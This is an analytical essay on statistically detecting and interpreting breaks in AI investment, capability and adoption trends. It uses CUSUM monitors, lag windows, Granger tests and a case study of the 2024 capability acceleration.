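Suppose, with invented dates and monthly data, that capital spending breaks in January 2027. A CUSUM with d = 1 and a threshold of 2.8, which gives one false alarm in 100 months, raises the watch after about six months, in July. The plan allows 3 to 44 months between capital spending and a released model, with a central value of 14. The analyst would then expect a break in capabilities between April 2027 and September 2030, most likely around March 2028. The analyst should count from the estimated break date, because counting from the alarm would shift every later date by the detection delay.

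The second threshold depends on the length of the window. To keep the chance of a false second break to 10% over a 44-month window, the capabilities CUSUM can average only one false alarm in about 420 months, which requires a threshold of 4.2. At that threshold it detects a break after nine months on average, so a break in March 2028 would raise the full alarm around December 2028.

If the noise is independent, the two-step alarm sounds falsely about once in 1,000 months, because a false watch occurs once in 100 months and a tenth of those lead to a false full alarm. But when inputs have broken and the change goes no further, the chance of a false full alarm is still 10%, and this figure matters more to anyone acting on the watch.

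A slow detection could take 15 months, so a watch covering the entire lag range would stay open until December 2031, when few people would still take it seriously. It would be better to lower confidence gradually. Suppose the analyst initially gives the change a 70% chance of spreading and uses the earlier prior for the lag (mean 14 months, standard deviation 10 months) with negative lags excluded. If capabilities haven't broken after 14 months, the chance that the change will still spread is 56%. It falls to 29% after 24 months and 5% after 34 months.

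The analyst could end the watch when this probability falls below 10%, which happens after 31 months. Adding nine months for detection gives an end date of May 2030. The CUSUM on capabilities keeps running afterwards, so a later break would start a new watch.

A break in capabilities also opens a watch if there was no earlier one. It may mean the change started with algorithms, so the analyst should name adoption as the next series and also look for a later rise in inputs. This watch would be much shorter, because the plan puts the lag from a model's release to regular use at three months on average and 18 months at most.

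### Quarterly, irregular and late data

A monthly monitor can include quarterly figures by scoring them once every three months and adding zero in between. If the shocks to growth are permanent and independent from month to month, growth over k months has k times the monthly shift and √k times the monthly noise, so

dₖ = d × √k.

For a monthly d of 0.5, the quarterly value is 0.87. One quarterly score adds 0.375 on average after the break, the same as three monthly scores of 0.125 each. Quarterly publication therefore loses no evidence about a break that starts at the beginning of a quarter, but the evidence arrives later. The same formula works for irregular gaps if k is the number of months since the last reading. If the noise is mostly measurement error that fades, the analyst has to model it separately.

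Record benchmark scores arrive irregularly, and a month without one counts as zero progress. Treating that month as missing would leave only the months with gains and make capabilities seem to grow faster than they do. The series therefore mixes many zeros with occasional jumps, so the monitor's scores and thresholds should come from a model of that pattern instead of a normal distribution.

*Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (KV, Baba and colleagues, 2025) adapts the CUSUM to sensor readings that arrive late, out of order or not at all. A lost reading adds zero to the CUSUM if losses are as common after the break as before it. If half the readings go missing, the average detection delay roughly doubles.

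When a late reading arrives, the monitor has to put it back in its original place and recalculate every total from there on. Suppose the scores for January, February and March are −1, 1.5 and 1, and January's arrives last. In the correct order, the CUSUM runs 0, 1.5, 2.5, because it resets to zero whenever it would go negative. In order of arrival it runs 1.5, 2.5, 1.5, so January's score wrongly lowers the final total by 1. KV and colleagues show that the order of arrival doesn't change the threshold needed for a given rate of false alarms, as long as the analyst puts the readings back in their original order. They also argue that sending the newest reading first usually shortens the delay, so an analyst with a backlog should start with the latest report.

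If data go missing more often after a break, a gap is evidence of one. Suppose a company normally withholds its compute figures in 10% of quarters but does so in 30% during a rapid build-out. A missing figure would add log(0.3/0.1), or 1.1, to the total, and a published one would subtract 0.25. Nobody has measured such rates for AI companies, so it is safer for now to score a gap as zero.

Reporting delays also postpone the end of a watch. If adoption figures appear three months after the month they describe, a watch whose window runs through June can't end until September. The analyst should record both the date each reading describes and the date it was published, using the first to estimate breaks and lags and the second to measure how quickly the monitor would have raised its alarm.

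## Checking that an apparent sequence is real

Under the graded alarm, two breaks in the expected order count as a change that is spreading, but they can appear in that order when nothing has spread. Noise, data processing, chance, or a cause that runs in the opposite direction can each produce a false sequence.

### Noise that delays one alarm more than another

A detector can flag two series years apart even if they break in the same month. Suppose monthly growth rises by 5 percentage points in both series, but normally varies by 5 points in one and by 10 in the other. Relative to that variation, the size of the break is d = 1 in the first series and d = 0.5 in the second. Under the delay formula in Wang and Xie's *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), halving d makes the wait for an alarm four times as long. With a threshold of 5, the alarms come about 10 and 40 months after the break,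 so the simultaneous breaks appear to be 30 months apart.

Unequal noise can also make a real sequence appear reversed. If the noisier series breaks first and the quieter one follows 14 months later, the alarm for the noisier series comes in month 40 and the alarm for the quieter one in month 24.

The analyst should therefore compare estimated break dates, not alarm dates. Even estimated break dates can be imprecise. By the earlier formula for a jump, the 90% interval extends about eight months either side of the date for d = 1 and 31 months for d = 0.5. To check whether noise alone could explain the gap between two estimated dates, the analyst can simulate pairs of series that have the same noise levels as the real ones and break in the same month, then count how often their estimated dates are at least as far apart as those from the real data.

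### Smoothing that moves the date

Many official figures compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. In logarithms, that growth rate is the sum of the last four quarterly changes, so after a sudden speed-up it keeps rising for four quarters and reflects the change about four and a half months late on average. If the investment series uses quarter-on-quarter growth and the productivity series uses year-on-year growth, a break that occurs in both at once will seem to reach productivity slightly later. By contrast, a centred 13-month average includes six later months, so it starts to rise six months before the break.

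Interpolation can also make a break appear earlier than it happened. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130.0 on 20 June 2024, and o1-mini beat it with 136.6 on 12 September. A straight line between the two scores rises at 29 points a year from June, almost three months before anyone could use o1-mini. If the analyst instead carries the old record forward until the next release, as Epoch AI does in another version of its data, the whole rise comes in September.

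Processing every series in the same way and estimating the break dates from the least processed data available helps keep the processing from creating a false sequence. Putting an artificial break with a known date through the same steps will show any remaining shift in the estimated date.

### Matches that happen by chance

Three unrelated breaks fall in the expected order one time in six. Such a chance match becomes more likely if the analyst can choose among several series. With two input series, three capability series and five adoption series, there are 30 ways to pick one from each group, and on average five of those would be in the expected order by chance.

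A wide lag window is also easy to match by chance. The plan's full range for the lag from capital spending to a released model is 3 to 44 months. If inputs and capabilities each break once, at random, in the same five years, capabilities will break 3 to 44 months after inputs 42% of the time. For a window of 11 to 17 months, the figure is 8%. A match with the full range is therefore at most 2.4 times as probable if the change spread from inputs to capabilities as it is if the breaks are unrelated.

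### A separate cause for each break

Breaks that occur close together can have separate causes. McCarthy's *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* describes a US example. Preparations for the Y2K computer-date problem and the rise of the internet drove spending on computers and software in the late 1990s, which slowed in 2000. Communications companies then invested heavily in 2000, probably because they overestimated future profits. Someone who saw only the dates might have concluded that the boom had spread from computers to communications.

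A comparison series can help identify separate causes. If lower interest rates raised spending on AI data centres, they should also have raised spending on warehouses and offices. If only AI spending rose, the cause is probably specific to AI.

### Causes that run backwards or in a loop

The economist James Tobin told a conference of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston that leads and lags are "no evidence about causation whatsoever". He illustrated this by comparing the timing of money and income in two model economies, one in which money causes nothing and one in which it drives the business cycle.

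Investment can break before capabilities because developers spend in anticipation of better models. Suppose a developer discovers in January that a new training method works, orders more chips in February and releases the model in September, having trained it on chips it already owned. Investment breaks seven months before capabilities, well inside the planned range, although the discovery caused both. To check for this, the analyst can find out which chips trained the model. If the data centre for the new chips opened after training ended, the extra spending can't explain the model's score.

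Revenue from users also pays for compute, which turns the sequence into a loop. Suppose inputs break in January 2027, capabilities in March 2028 and adoption in June 2028, and the extra revenue leads to a second break in inputs in December 2028. An analyst whose data begin in 2028 would see capabilities break first, then adoption, then inputs. There can also be a shorter loop within capabilities, when AI speeds up AI research. METR gives this as its main explanation for the possible second acceleration after October 2025. In that case, capabilities can break again without an earlier break in spending.

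An event outside the loop between investment, capabilities and adoption gives better evidence of cause than the order of the dates. If an electrical transformer arrives late and delays one developer's data centre, that developer loses compute for a reason unrelated to its revenue or expectations. If its next model is weaker, that is evidence that compute affects capabilities.

### What a Granger test shows

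Economists have a standard test for whether one series leads another. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed that x causes y if forecasts of y are more accurate with the past values of x than with all other available information alone. Nobody can include all available information, so the simplest version of the test compares two regressions:

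yₜ = a·yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

yₜ = a·yₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

Suppose there are 50 observations, and adding x cuts the total squared error from 100 to 90. The test statistic is (100 − 90)/(90/49), or 5.4. This is above the 5% critical value of about 4.0, so x "Granger-causes" y. This means x helps to forecast y, which it could do without affecting y. Investment would pass this test if investors simply foresaw better models.

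The test reveals little when series follow steady trends. Granger gives the example of two series that both rise in an exact straight line. Each predicts the other perfectly, and the data can't show whether one causes the other. Many AI series are close to straight lines on a log scale.

Structural breaks can make unrelated series pass a Granger-causality test. Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés (2008), in *Granger-Causality in the presence of structural breaks*, simulated independent series whose trends bend at 30% and 70% of the sample. The false positive rate should have been 5%, but with 50 observations it was 99%. Their regression has no constant or trend, so past values of the supposed cause partly stand in for the missing trend. A regression that included both terms would probably do better. They also report a 93% false positive rate when the test is run on growth rates, which is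 hard to reconcile with their stated settings. The breaks change growth by at most 0.02 per period, while the noise in growth has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

Larger breaks in growth can mislead the test. Suppose growth in inputs jumps in month 20 and growth in capabilities jumps in month 34, for unrelated reasons. Outside those 14 months, both series grow slowly or both grow fast, so the past growth of either one helps to forecast the other. The test may therefore indicate causality in both directions.

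Breaks can also hide a real link. *Granger causality test for heteroskedastic and structural-break time series* (2023) simulated pairs of series in which one drove the other after 15 periods. The ordinary Granger test detected the link in 75% of pairs when the noise was stable, but in only 57% when the noise contained breaks. A version that adjusts for changes in the noise detected it in 86% of the pairs with breaks. Each series had 600 observations, equivalent to 50 years of monthly data.

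Removing the breaks before running the test doesn't solve the problem, because the ordinary fluctuations that remain can't show whether the break spread.

Macroeconomists had several of these difficulties when they tested whether money leads income. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes the econometricians Kilian and Lütkepohl on these tests. Early tests on the two series alone suggested that money came first, but the result weakened when researchers added variables and changed with the method of removing trends. A missing third variable could produce a false link or hide a real one. Researchers then asked how income responds to *unexpected* changes in money growth. The AI equivalent is to study how capabilities respond to unexpected changes in compute, such as the one caused by the delayed data centre.

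Failing the test doesn't show that x has no effect, either. *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy* gives examples in which money steadies output but doesn't help to forecast it. Compute could behave similarly if developers bought more of it whenever algorithmic progress slowed. Suppose compute growth rises from fourfold to eightfold a year. In the model of Ho and colleagues, this raises compute's contribution to capabilities from 0.23 to 0.35 points a year. If the contribution of algorithms falls from 0.30 to 0.18 at the same time, the total stays at 0.53. There is then a break in the compute trend but not in the capabilities trend, even though the extra compute prevented a slowdown.

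### When spending rises and use does not follow

A change can also stall partway through the sequence. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the US telecommunications boom to 1997 and of the bust to 2000. Changes in technology and regulation set off the boom and made demand very hard to forecast, and the forecasts proved highly inaccurate. In June 2001, the Deseret News reported that only 5% of the optical fibre in the ground was active. That figure overstates the waste, because digging is the expensive part and companies lay spare fibre on purpose, but use had clearly fallen far behind capacity.

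The spending produced networks, so the first link in the sequence had worked, but use followed capacity much more slowly than investors expected. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* attributes the delay to investors arriving before search engines, social media and online marketplaces had become popular. It also reports that telecom networks eventually used all the idle fibre from the boom. A monitor with no time limit would therefore have recorded a slow success, but a three-year window would have made the sequence look like a failure.

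Measuring how much of the new capacity is in use gives an earlier warning than waiting for the window to close. For AI, Sevilla finds that demand for tokens appears to be outgrowing capacity, which makes a repeat of 2001 less likely. The analyst should also keep testing inputs for a downward break, because telecommunications spending collapsed within a few years. If higher spending was the reason for starting a watch, the watch should end when spending falls back.

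### Stronger checks

Matching dates are more convincing when there is a known mechanism. Kim and colleagues use both common-break tests and the basic science of climate change to link greenhouse gases to warming. For AI, the mechanism is less precise, so the analyst needs more checks. The simplest is to publish the plan in advance, which prevents choosing among 30 combinations afterwards.

A real effect should also be larger where exposure is larger. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, a developer whose compute growth rises from fourfold to eightfold a year should gain an extra 0.12 points a year in capabilities. Suppose its capabilities growth rises from 0.53 to 0.80 points a year, while that of a rival with unchanged compute growth rises from 0.53 to 0.68. The first increase is 0.12 larger, as predicted. The remaining 0.15 is common to both developers and needs another explanation, such as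 a new training method.

This comparison can fail if the developer bought more chips because it already had a better model. It can also understate the effect of compute if the rival copies the developer's methods. Differences in compute that developers didn't choose, such as those caused by export controls or a late grid connection, are more informative. Adoption can be checked in the same way. If better models raise productivity, the gains should be larger in software than in construction, where models can do less of the work.

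Placebo dates test whether the method finds a response where there shouldn't be one. The analyst pretends that inputs broke in some other month and measures how much the slope of capabilities changed 14 months later. If 12 of 40 false dates show a change at least as large as the real one, the real one is unremarkable. Most AI series are too short for this test. If the data cover four years, capabilities broke in the middle, and measuring the slopes takes a year on each side, almost every false date would pick up the real break. A placebo series, which the supposed cause shouldn't affect, is often more practical.

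### What caused the 2024 acceleration?

These checks can help choose between two explanations of the 2024 acceleration in capabilities. One is that it resulted from earlier growth in compute. The other is that it came from reasoning models and the reinforcement learning developers used to train them.

Timing barely helps to show whether the surge in chip sales led to the later gains in capabilities. Sales surged in 2023, but nobody has dated the surge more closely. A January start would put it 15 months before the estimated ECI break in April 2024 and 20 months before the release of the first reasoning models that September. A December start would shorten those lags to four and nine months. Under the plan, getting from working chips to a released model can take 3 to 20 months, so all four lags fit. The surge also came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so buyers may have been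 responding to earlier progress.

Growth in training compute can't easily explain an acceleration this large. For capabilities to improve 1.85 times as fast in the model of Ho and colleagues, compute would have to contribute 0.68 points a year instead of 0.23, which requires training compute to grow 57-fold a year (exp(0.68/0.168)). Even a speed-up of 1.3 times, the low end of Epoch's interval, requires about tenfold growth a year, while Space War reports an average of only 5.3-fold. The calculation assumes that an estimate from Meta's Llama models applies to the whole industry, but the shortfall is large.

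Individual models point the same way. The table combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with its September 2026 capability scores.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (10²⁴ operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |

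From GPT-4 to GPT-5, training compute grew about 1.6-fold a year. The estimates are rough, but even the lowest figure for GPT-4 and the highest for GPT-5 imply growth of less than fourfold a year. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored three points lower.

The two DeepSeek models are the closest thing here to a controlled experiment, because the company built R1, a reasoning model, from V3. R1 used about 18% more compute and scored 6.6 points higher. Based on estimates by Ho and colleagues, that much extra compute equals less than three weeks of progress, while 6.6 points equals more than nine months at the pace before the 2024 break. The difference in METR's time horizon is smaller, at 27 minutes for R1 and 18 for V3, and the margins of error overlap.

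Non-reasoning models provide the best evidence that reasoning did not cause all of the acceleration. Their highest score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 130.0 in June, or about 11 points a year, before anyone had released a reasoning model. It reached 137.6 in February 2025, at much the same rate. Epoch's slope for these models is lower because it starts with GPT-4. Measuring from February 2024, after a nearly flat year, makes the later pace look faster, but some of the acceleration may have begun before reasoning models, through compute, better data or better algorithms.

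WeirdML V2, the only metric that showed no acceleration, is an imperfect placebo series. More compute should improve performance on most tasks, including those that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2 therefore favours the reasoning account, but only weakly, because the benchmark has little early data.

The two accounts also overlap. Epoch AI notes that developers began to use written-out reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more compute for running models within the same few months. All three need chips, so the 2023 surge may have made the new methods affordable. Testing the same trained model with short and long reasoning would show how much of its score depends on the compute it uses to answer.

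On this evidence, reasoning and reinforcement learning probably explain most of the acceleration, and compute played a smaller or enabling part. An analyst should record 2024 as a capabilities break with no confirmed input break before it, and so can't use it to estimate the lag from spending to capabilities.
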